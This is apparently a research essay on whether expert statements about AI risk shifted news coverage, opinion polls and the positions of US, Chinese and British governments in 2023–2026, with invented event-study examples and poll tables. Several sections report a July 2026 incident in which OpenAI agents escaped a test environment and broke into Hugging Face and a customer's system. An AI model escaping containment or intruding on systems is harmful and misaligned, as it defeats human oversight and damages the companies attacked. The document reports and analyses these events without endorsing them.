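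Earlier exposure to extinction warnings probably affects any test of them run today. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that extinction had entered the mainstream conversation, and that people outside the laboratories increasingly heard the warnings as a safety alarm. A weak result in a new experiment could therefore mean that the warnings do not work, or that they had already changed participants' views before the experiment began.

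Experiments can also exaggerate the effect a new statement would have in ordinary life. Experimenters make participants read the message, while most people who come across a news story about an open letter scroll past it.

The best available design would study legislators, as the Schiffs did, and follow them over a long period, as Hjort did. A researcher could have scientists brief a random selection of legislators about a new statement, then record which of them sponsor or vote for a matching bill over the next two years. Because legislators take cues from each other, it would be safer to randomise whole states, but there are only 50. With 25 in each group, chance alone could easily produce a 20-point difference in the share of states that pass a law.

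## News coverage and opinion polls over time

A statement usually reaches every state on the same day, so researchers can rarely compare people who heard about it with people who did not. Instead, they can compare the weeks before and after it. In an event study, they estimate what would have happened if the earlier trend had continued, and attribute to the statement only the difference between that estimate and the observed result.

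### An invented example

Suppose newspapers print 108, 112, 116 and 120 articles about AI risk in four successive weeks. Scientists then publish a statement, and the count jumps to 180. That is 66 more than the average of the previous four weeks. But coverage was already growing by four articles a week, so 124 articles would have been expected anyway, and the excess is only 56. If the next two weeks bring 150 and 132 articles, when the trend would have given 128 and 132, the excess falls to 22 and then to zero. The statement produced 78 extra articles over two weeks.

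Now suppose that an AI agent broke into a company one week before the statement, raising that week's count from 120 articles to 200. Reporters would have kept writing about the break-in for a while even without the statement. If half of the 80 extra articles carried over into the next week, we should expect 164 articles without the statement. If 70% carried over, we should expect 180, the number that newspapers printed.

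| What the analyst assumes (all numbers invented) | Expected articles in the statement's week | Actual articles | Credited to the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trend and no incident | 114 | 180 | 66 |
| A rising trend and no incident | 124 | 180 | 56 |
| The trend, plus half of the incident's extra coverage | 164 | 180 | 16 |
| The trend, plus 70% of the incident's extra coverage | 180 | 180 | 0 |

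The analyst can't work out the right percentage from these counts, because the statement came before coverage of the break-in had time to fade.

July 2026 closely resembled this example. OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in a week before company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", and the economists' statement and the UN Panel's report came out the same month.

Researchers can partly address this by counting only articles that use a phrase from the statement, since a break-in alone would not lead reporters to write about "pacing the frontier". They can also repeat the calculation for weeks in which nobody published a statement. If a fifth of those weeks also show an excess of 56 articles, the excess after the statement is not unusual.

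*Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) applies a similar method to nine topics. The researchers counted news articles and Google searches by month and looked for months well above the trend. They found 48 peaks in the news and 40 in searches, then asked ChatGPT and Gemini to name a prominent event for each. This is a sensible way to check that the peaks are real, but a poor way to find their causes, because almost every month contains some prominent event. Monthly data would also merge everything that happened in July 2026 into a single peak.

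Another problem with search data is that people who search for "superintelligence" may want to ban it, invest in it or find out what it means. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) combines searches for 20 AI-related terms into an index of public attention and compares it with a survey question about how much Americans have heard about AI. The correlation is 0.57, but it is based on only three points in time. Three pairs of random numbers would have a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 60% of the time.

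### What reporters wrote

The effect of the two 2023 statements on news coverage is hard to isolate, mainly because coverage of AI had already risen. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) counted AI stories in a group of online outlets that included Forbes and Fox News. The monthly average was 132 in the six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and 842 afterwards. Comparing the summer of 2023 with the summer of 2022 would therefore mostly measure the effect of ChatGPT rather than that of the statements.

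The type of story is a little more informative. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted articles in the Swedish press by the kind of risk they discussed. From January 2023, articles about short-term risks increased the most, while those about long-term risks rose modestly. Most articles made no central argument about risk. If the pause letter and the extinction-risk statement had dominated the Swedish debate, we would expect a larger rise in articles about long-term risks, starting in spring rather than January.

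A count of articles also doesn't show whether they discussed what the signers wanted. In 2023 reporters had few proposals to discuss. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told The New York Times that the organisers of the extinction-risk statement "didn't want to push for a very large menu" of interventions. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) adds that the signers did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it.

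The later statements gave reporters more substance to cover. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* has a headline about celebrities, but the article quotes the demand in full, including both conditions for lifting the ban. Nolan wrote mostly about the substance of "Pacing the Frontier", explaining what the signers were asking for and describing the wording as slightly vague. She also gave a good deal of space to the break-in at Hugging Face, so even this article would be hard to classify as coverage of the letter or of the incident.

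Some coverage of the economists' statement focused on job losses. The newsletter Platformer called it the loudest warning yet about AI and jobs. The New Republic wrote that the signers believed AI would displace vast stretches of the workforce, and also complained that AI makes people dumber. Platformer also noted that in a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists a month earlier, half had expected no net change in jobs. Counting articles would not distinguish stories about job losses from stories about what the organisers wanted.

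A researcher would need daily counts of the stories that mention each statement's request to measure how long attention to it lasted. Fortune (2026) cited "Pacing the Frontier" on 10 September, six weeks after its release, which suggests that attention to it lasted beyond the first week. The article was about why a warning by Jacob Coxon had gone viral, and it counted his case as at least the fifth notable resignation over safety or mass statement from the leading laboratories since 2023. The letter was by then background to Coxon's warning, and any study of public opinion that autumn would have to account for both.

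### Polls that repeated a question

Polls are more directly related to politics than article counts are, but an event study needs the same question asked before and after the event. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare because most surveys cover only one point in time.

Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest series in the table below. Since 2021 it has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose by 14 points between December 2022 and early August 2023, then hardly moved for three years. The period of the rise includes both 2023 statements, the release of GPT-4 and most of the months in which people first tried ChatGPT. Pew did not conduct a poll between these events, so its data can't separate their effects.

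Pew's last two readings, 50% and 52%, were taken before and after the superintelligence statement of October 2025. The latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so opinion could easily have stayed the same. Pew's question is also about AI in daily life, and someone could become much more afraid of superintelligence without changing their mind about everyday uses such as AI in email.

The polling firm YouGov has asked a question much closer to the scientists' warnings, namely how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. On 3 April 2023, shortly after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 Americans were very or somewhat concerned. The previous question had asked about a pause and mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have frightened people, but YouGov got about the same result when it changed the wording later that month. In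 November, six months after the extinction-risk statement, the figure was 43%. MarketingProfs reports that it was 36% at the end of 2024.

Any increase in concern about extinction that the 2023 statements caused had disappeared within about 20 months. Concern then rose again, and YouGov (2025) found that 37% of respondents were concerned in March 2025 and 43% in late June, four months before the superintelligence statement.

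| Pollster | Answer | Readings | Statements between readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (Nov 2021), 38% (Dec 2022), 52% (Aug 2023), 51% (Aug 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) | Both 2023 texts before the third; superintelligence before the last |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (Apr 2023), 43% (Nov 2023), 36% (Dec 2024), 37% (Mar 2025), 43% (June 2025) | Extinction risk before the second |
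| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) | Superintelligence probably before the last |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (Apr 2025), 55% (Mar 2026), 53% (Sept 2026) | Superintelligence before the second; July 2026 texts before the last |
| Quinnipiac | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% (Apr 2025), 74% (Mar 2026) | Superintelligence before the second |

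Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes a similar fall and recovery. The recent increase is largest among adults under 30. In 2024, 27% of them thought AI does more harm than good, and 47% think so now. Open letters are unlikely to have persuaded young adults so much more than everyone else. Worries about finding a first job seem a likelier cause, since the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose 13 points in the last year.

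The Quinnipiac series comes closest to a before-and-after test of the July 2026 statements. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, put the figure at 53%. The answer therefore changed little over a period that included two expert statements, a UN report and a serious break-in. These events may have changed more specific opinions, but that is hard to check because Quinnipiac published no comparable March result for its question about human survival.

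The superintelligence statement came out during the 11-point rise before March 2026, but the earlier trend is a reason not to credit the statement with any of that rise. In YouGov's surveys, the share of Americans expecting AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, or about two points a month. If that trend had continued, the figure would have reached about 56% by late October without any statement. A November poll that found 55% would therefore be no evidence that the statement worked, even though 55% is 21 points above the December 2024 figure.

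The earlier trend is less of a problem in Britain, where YouGov had tracked for six years which threats people thought most likely to end humanity. In 2023 the share naming AI suddenly rose by 10 percentage points, which is the kind of change an event study is designed to detect. But YouGov mentions both the extinction-risk statement and the arrival of programs like ChatGPT in its account, and the tracker data cannot separate their effects.

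Ordinary polls are also too small to detect a modest effect. Suppose a fifth of the country hears of a statement, and it makes 10% of them newly concerned about extinction. National concern then rises by two percentage points. YouGov's June 2025 survey had a margin of error of about four points, so two surveys of that size would have to differ by nearly six points to show a change with confidence. A flat series of polls rules out a large shift in opinion, but the statement could still have persuaded several million people.

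### Comparisons that mislead

Filling gaps in a poll series with another firm's results can create a false trend. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that 71% of Americans told YouGov in May 2026 that AI was developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64% in a late September survey for the Associated Press. This difference is more likely to come from the firms recruiting different people and offering different answer choices than from the July warnings reassuring people.

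Wording matters even more in questions about extinction. In September 2026, 73% of Quinnipiac's respondents were concerned that AI could "potentially threaten human survival". That same month, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac's figure is 30 points higher than YouGov's 43% from June 2025, but much of that gap could come from the word "potentially" rather than a change in opinion.

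Pollsters also tend to ask about AI when it is in the news. Quinnipiac introduced its September results with recent warnings about rogue AI agents, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* introduces its British poll with a series of warnings from that week. These surveys probably measured concern near a peak, and only a later survey with the same questions could show whether it lasted.

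The national average can hide diverging trends. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, the share concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If scientists' authority were the main cause, concern should have risen at least somewhat among conservatives too, since they did not distrust AI scientists much more than liberals did in the 2025 survey by Walter and colleagues. Party politics looks like a better explanation, since President Trump opposes slowing AI down. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that in late 2024, before Trump returned to office, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to trust AI to act in the public interest. Scientists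 may still have persuaded people in both groups, with Trump's opposition cancelling the effect among conservatives.

### Polls released with a statement

Campaigners often publish a poll alongside a statement. Three days before its superintelligence statement, the Future of Life Institute published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which reports that three-quarters of American adults want strong regulation of AI. The polling firm, Bryson Gillette, interviewed 2,000 people from 29 September to 5 October, according to its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

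The sample is a respectable size, and the result is in line with other polls. Gallup found in 2025 that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep rules on AI safety even if AI developed more slowly. But the institute's poll came before the statement, so it cannot show that the statement changed anyone's mind. The campaign can use it to argue that the public already agrees. Evaluators could use it as a proper baseline if the institute repeated the same questions with a similar sample.

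Campaigners can also poll people on a statement's exact wording. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, in which 70% of American voters agreed with the extinction-risk statement. In a 2024 survey, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same wording. These results don't show that agreement fell by 30 points, because American voters and Harvard undergraduates are very different groups.

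The September 2026 polls on a pause are also single readings. Quinnipiac found that 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% preferred a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found more support for slowing development than for stopping it. These results are more encouraging for the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" than for those who want a prohibition, but they do not show that either group created the support.

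### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

Public opinion affects policy mostly through officeholders, whom researchers can also survey repeatedly. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked the same questions of 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and of 504 in May and June 2023. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share expecting AI's overall impact by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

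These are large changes for a single year, and they happened among people with some political power. Hatz and colleagues connect them with the release of ChatGPT but say they can't rule out other influences. One of these is the pause letter, which appeared two months before the second survey. The two surveys used separate samples, so they do not show which individuals changed their minds.

The second survey was under way around the time the Center for AI Safety released the extinction-risk statement. If the interview dates are available, researchers could compare officials who answered in the days before the release with those who answered in the days after. ChatGPT would have affected both groups about equally, so a difference between them would be much better evidence about the statement's effect than the 18-point rise is. With 504 officials, however, the comparison would detect only a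 large effect.

Across both surveys, 57% of these officials thought their local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

AI was an issue in the November 2026 US midterm campaigns. A month before the vote, Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported for the Associated Press that data centres had become a prominent issue in major races. The voters they interviewed included a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and a Utah science teacher who was frustrated that Trump opposed regulation.

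Concern about extinction seems to have had little to do with how important voters considered AI, at least before the summer. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters held the first view without naming AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. That is roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction, hardly more than the 6% among all voters. The July break-in and the later warnings may have changed this by November.

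Voters who did care about AI had no obvious party to choose. Labow reports that in the September survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. Ortutay and Sanders add that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but many of them presumably disapproved of him on other subjects and would have voted against his party anyway.

Worries about jobs and data centres explain AI's place in the campaigns better than the scientists' warnings do. Pew found that the share of Americans expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, while its measure of general concern stayed flat. Quinnipiac University Poll found that the share of employed people worried about AI making their own job obsolete rose from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026. Opposition to local data centres also grew between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's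 two surveys, and the scientists' statements had not mentioned the neighbours' complaints. The evidence for child safety as an explanation is weaker because it comes from message tests, such as the one by Trippenbach and colleagues, which did not measure votes.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. In YouGov's surveys, the share of workers expecting AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, so many people seem to have feared for others' jobs more than their own. In September 2026 about eight in ten Americans said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, the same share as for protecting workers, so the polls do not show that voters dismissed the scientists' concerns.

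Comparing districts would separate these explanations better than national polls can. If voters cared about AI mainly because of electricity bills and construction sites, those living near a planned data centre should have cared most. Distance from a data centre should have made little difference if they cared mainly because of warnings about losing control of AI.

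## Changes in government positions

When officials change their position, they usually publish a dated text and give reasons, so researchers can trace each change individually. An expert statement may have been necessary for the change, hastened one that was coming anyway, supplied only the wording, or made no visible difference. Even proof that a statement changed an official's position would not show that it changed policy, because a congressman can call for mandatory rules without any being enacted.

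### The break-in and the letter

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack that it believed an AI agent had carried out on its own. Five days later, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that the attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. Employees of AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. The next day Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had also got into a customer's system at a second company. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI released a technical report on 26 August about the warning signs it had missed. A legislator who spoke in early September had therefore heard news of the incident much more recently than of the letter.

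The letter and the incident drew attention to different dangers. In the text that thezvi reproduces, the employees write that companies "could be close to automating AI research", and that progress might then outpace anyone's ability to control the resulting systems. They do not mention the break-in. Someone moved mainly by the letter would therefore be expected to talk about AI systems that build their successors, and someone moved mainly by the incident about hacking and escaped agents. This is only a rough test of which one influenced a person, because politicians simplify and some signers mentioned recent events when explaining why they signed.

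The break-in could change minds that years of warnings had not. Until then, the blogger thezvi, who follows the debate closely and endorsed the letter, had opposed forcing companies to slow down. Afterwards, thezvi thought OpenAI in particular might have to stop and fix its models.

### Three announcements by US legislators

A week after the letter's release, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, endorsed it in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026). On 3 September, five state legislators jointly appealed to the AI companies in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The same day, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*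 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders).

| | Gottheimer, 4 August | State sponsors, 3 September | Sanders and Casar, 3 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert statement named | "Pacing the Frontier" | None | None |
| Closest match to a statement | Restates the letter's request | "pace the frontier of AI development" | A ban on superintelligence |
| Mention of AI that automates AI research | Only in restating the letter | None | None |
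| Recent incidents cited | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who should act | The government | AI companies | Congress and a new agency |
| Main demand | Mandatory rules | A negotiated framework for pacing | A permanent ban and a temporary pause |

All three texts cite the incidents. Automated research, the letter's main concern, appears only where Gottheimer restates the letter's request. By the rough test above, the incidents alarmed these legislators more than the letter did.

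The letter probably led Congressman Gottheimer to back an international effort to manage the rate of automated AI development, but there is no sign that it affected his demand for mandatory rules. He wrote that the incidents made it clear that the country needs "clear, mandatory rules of the road", which the letter's signers had not requested, and continued, "That's why I support" the letter. By his own account, then, the incidents were the reason for his position, and the letter was a convenient thing to support. The international effort is better evidence of the letter's influence, because a congressman reacting to a break-in alone would have had little reason to think of it.

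The letter more plausibly influenced the state sponsors. Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes of New York, Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois, and Scott Wiener of California had all led the passage of AI safety laws in their states, so they were already concerned about AI. Their new demand was that all the leading laboratories immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the companies would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify.

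A break-in by itself gives a legislator reasons to demand better containment or penalties for the company responsible, but it doesn't obviously suggest that rival companies should negotiate a common speed. That idea follows from the letter's argument that competition keeps any company from slowing down alone, which the sponsors repeat in nearly the same words. The sponsors also went further than the employees, who wanted Washington to develop tools the world might need later. Bores and colleagues say they turned to the companies because AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act.

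The sponsors could have got the idea of joint pacing elsewhere. Axios reported that Anthropic had called on 4 June for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, and that Altman spoke after the break-in of having to "pace the rate of AI development". Altman also said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, so the sponsors may have borrowed a phrase that came partly from a company they were addressing. The letter seems to have given them their wording and probably the idea of joint pacing, while the incidents seem to have made the matter urgent. A draft from the week between OpenAI's disclosure and the letter would help settle this, especially if it demanded only better security.

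### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders's change of position is the largest of the three, and researchers can date it fairly well. In March 2026 he introduced S. 4214, the bill to halt data-centre construction, which quotes the superintelligence statement of October 2025 but would not ban superintelligence. In September he proposed a ban. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* described his demand for a pause as renewed and the ban as new, and called him the first prominent American politician to propose such a ban.

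According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI. It would also stop work on other advanced AI until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. A cabinet-level agency, advised by a board of AI experts, would monitor the most capable systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements against superintelligence.

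The ban resembles the one demanded in October 2025, but it is permanent, and the bill's expert board only gives advice. The ban in the statement that Hardin quotes could end once scientists and the public were satisfied. The bill's definition is also much wider than the signers', which required AI to outperform all humans. The bill covers any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. A regulator might well conclude that it bans Astra, the model OpenAI released on the day of the announcement. Axios reports that the company's president thought Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence.

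Sanders and Casar therefore do not appear to have copied the signers' text, but they may have taken the basic idea from it. Sanders knew of the October statement, since he had quoted it in March, so the claim of influence passes that hoop test. The content of the bill is also evidence of influence, because none of the summer's incidents involved a superintelligence. Proposing a permanent ban in response to escaped agents requires a forecast of where the technology is going, and expert warnings are an obvious source of one.

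An opponent of the bill gives this argument some support. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected that the ban would sacrifice benefits "based largely on predictions about what AI might become". He also argued that China would keep developing advanced AI and gain a strategic advantage. Castro had no reason to give the scientists undue credit, and he too thought predictions were behind the bill, though he does not say where they came from.

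The evidence that the incidents prompted the proposed ban is its timing and the sponsors' stated reasons. Sanders had known about the October statement for at least five months without proposing a ban. He proposed one six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and eight days after its technical report. Eight days is a short time to draft a bill but long enough to write a summary, and the sponsors had not yet released the full text. Their announcement cites recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It also holds the three companies to their promises to stop or pause development if they could not keep it safe. The sponsors mention no statements by scientists, although Sanders had quoted two of them in March.

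The sponsors' later explanations are less useful. On 8 September, five days after Sanders announced the bill, the researcher Jacob Coxon said that he had resigned from Anthropic because he no longer thought it possible to develop AI safely. Sanders responded that even AI's own developers saw it as a possible threat to humanity, and Common Dreams quotes him adding, "That is why I will soon be introducing legislation". Coxon's resignation cannot have caused the bill, because Sanders had already announced it. Sanders may have meant such warnings in general, but a researcher who saw the quotation without the dates could easily have concluded that Coxon's resignation prompted the bill.

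Some invented numbers help to show what supporters and sceptics of the statement's influence disagree about. Imagine 100 senators with Sanders's views who have all just heard about the break-in. Suppose that 40 would propose a ban in a world with the October statement, and 30 in a world without it. If the statement put nobody off, then 10 of the 40 needed it, and the chance that Sanders was one of them is 25%:

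(40 − 30) ÷ 40 = 0.25

If only 10 senators would have proposed a ban without the statement, the chance rises to 75%. So the answer depends mostly on how easily Sanders could have got the idea elsewhere. He had other sources, including *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for stopping superintelligence worldwide a month before the October statement. Most likely, experts' arguments, including the statement, led Sanders to consider a ban, and the incidents determined when he chose it.

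Few other members of Congress followed. Common Dreams reported in September that the Senate committee responsible for technology policy had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months. This section names Gottheimer, Sanders and Casar because they responded, but they are three of the 535 voting members of Congress. A fair estimate of the statements' influence would compare the positions of all 535 before and after July, including those who read the letter and did nothing.

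### The White House

"Pacing the Frontier" was a request to the US government, so the Trump administration's response is the most direct test of its effect on policy. The administration was at first openly hostile to international control of AI. In September 2025, the same week that campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

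| Date | Position or action | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Rejects global governance of AI | Opposition to control by international bodies |
| Spring and summer 2026, before the letter | Restricts access to some Anthropic and OpenAI models | The models' capabilities |
| 13 September 2026 | Trump calls warnings exaggerated but concedes a need for some regulation | The lead over China |
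| 14 September | Trump calls AI risks a "hoax" | A "SMART PRESIDENT" is enough |
| 29 September | Trump announces an accord with AI companies | Companies should police themselves |
| 4 October | Trump announces the "Super Intelligence Force" | American leadership in AI |
| Early November | "I don't mind guardrails" | The United States must not fall far behind China |
| 19 November | Opposes "any form of robust regulation" | None beyond careful management of AI's "bad elements" |

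The administration took its toughest action before the employees had published anything. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. Axios writes that this prompted the administration to become the industry's gatekeeper. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. The employees acknowledged some of this when their letter proposed "building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". Government restrictions based on what a model can do are good evidence for the rival explanation that new capabilities, rather than statements, changed policy.

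Trump's rhetoric then moved in the opposite direction. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that he called dire warnings about AI exaggerated after industry leaders asked for a slowdown. He blamed unnamed "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). A day later, CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported his claim that the country needed only a smart president. He also described efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) noted how personal Trump had made the debate.

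These remarks suggest that the warnings had some effect on Trump, but the opposite of what was intended. The letter was only one of several things that could have irritated him, and Coxon's resignation and the appeals from company leaders were more recent. The backlash also doesn't seem to have lasted. Within about two weeks, Trump had announced an accord that included internal and external reviews of AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

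Expert warnings may not explain why Trump announced the new task force three weeks after the "hoax" remark. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that he had met the leaders of the largest AI companies the week before the announcement. Altman had also said in July that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. If the administration did become more cautious, company leaders could have influenced it, since they had more direct access to the president than the letter's signers and some of them also wanted more caution.

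The task force also fits none of the statements well. Trump created it to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists director of national intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among its leaders. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers it would have. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) lists consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies as groups the task force will consult, but does not list scientists. The task force is meant to win the race that the signers of October 2025 wanted to stop, though its name draws on "superintelligence",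 a word they helped make political.

Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump told CBS in November that he did not mind guardrails and was open to working with Democrats on them. This looks like a reversal mainly when compared with his position on 14 September. It is hardly a change from 13 September, when he had already conceded a need for some regulation. Anyone measuring a politician's movement should use several earlier statements as the baseline, especially for one who speaks as often and as freely as Trump.

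The midterm elections may also explain the softer tone. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, so Trump would need their votes to pass any AI law. The softer tone also had limits. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

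Nothing Trump announced that autumn supported the international work on pacing tools that the employees had requested, so the letter had no visible effect on the White House's position on that work. Officials could still be working on such tools privately. Budget requests or job advertisements for experts in verifying AI training would be better evidence of that than the president's statements in interviews.

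### China

China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, although Trump told CBS that it had no restrictions of the kind he feared. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

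The essay's content fits both explanations. Its reference to models escaping constraints resembles the events of the summer, which a Chinese official could have read about in any newspaper. The idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors, came from experts. But the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about it in 1965, so its appearance in the essay can't be traced to any particular statement. At most, it is evidence that experts' ideas had an influence that built up over decades.

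If scientists did influence the party, they were most likely Chinese scientists. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000 and teaches in Beijing, has signed several joint statements by Chinese and Western researchers about the dangers of advanced AI. A scientist of his standing doesn't need an open letter to reach Chinese officials, and an outsider would have great difficulty separating the effect of his private advice from that of the statements he signed.

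Other explanations for the November announcement are at least as good. The Chinese government put an AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023, and a Chinese technical committee listed loss of control among AI's risks in an official AI safety framework in 2024. The announcement may therefore have only accelerated an existing plan. China was also hosting the APEC summit of Pacific economies that month, and its leaders had a diplomatic reason to look responsible about AI while the United States was rejecting global rules.

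No particular statement made a visible difference in China, but this conclusion is less certain than the same conclusion about the White House. American officials leak, testify and publish, so a long search that finds nothing is some evidence that the statements had no effect. The Communist Party publishes few of its drafts and deliberations, so a search would probably find nothing even if scientists had persuaded the whole leadership. The *Qiushi* essay may also express its writer's views more than settled policy. If the coming AI law contains duties about loss of control that earlier Chinese drafts lacked, that would be better evidence of a change than the essay.

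### The United Kingdom

Britain's government had closer ties to the scientists than almost any other, but later moved away from the policies most of them favoured. In 2023 it hosted the Bletchley summit, founded an AI Safety Institute and commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models.

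The British government's position changed over about a month in early 2025. On 13 January Prime Minister Keir Starmer endorsed the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which aimed to speed up AI adoption and expand computing power. The first full International AI Safety Report came out on 29 January. On 11 February Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and three days later ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. By the end of 2025 the government had still not introduced the AI bill it had promised.

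Ministers presented AI as a source of economic growth, and said the Paris declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. They did not say the scientists were wrong. Donald Trump had returned to office on 20 January, and a government that wanted American investment had good reason to avoid regulating American companies. The final report came after the decision to adopt the opportunities plan, so it can't have caused or prevented it. But ministers had had an interim version since May 2024, so they knew its main findings when they changed direction.

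Britain kept the institute, which still tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, although ministers could have closed it. It is plausible that the change would have gone further without the report, because the scientific case for such tests may have helped to protect the institute. But the institute's usefulness to the security services would explain its survival just as well.

The government may also have influenced the scientists. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A year later Bengio and his colleagues dropped bias from the second edition of the safety report. They kept control of the content and may have had good scientific reasons for dropping it, but the British government supplied the report's secretariat. If British policy and the second edition agree on what matters, an evaluator cannot assume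 that the report influenced the policy.

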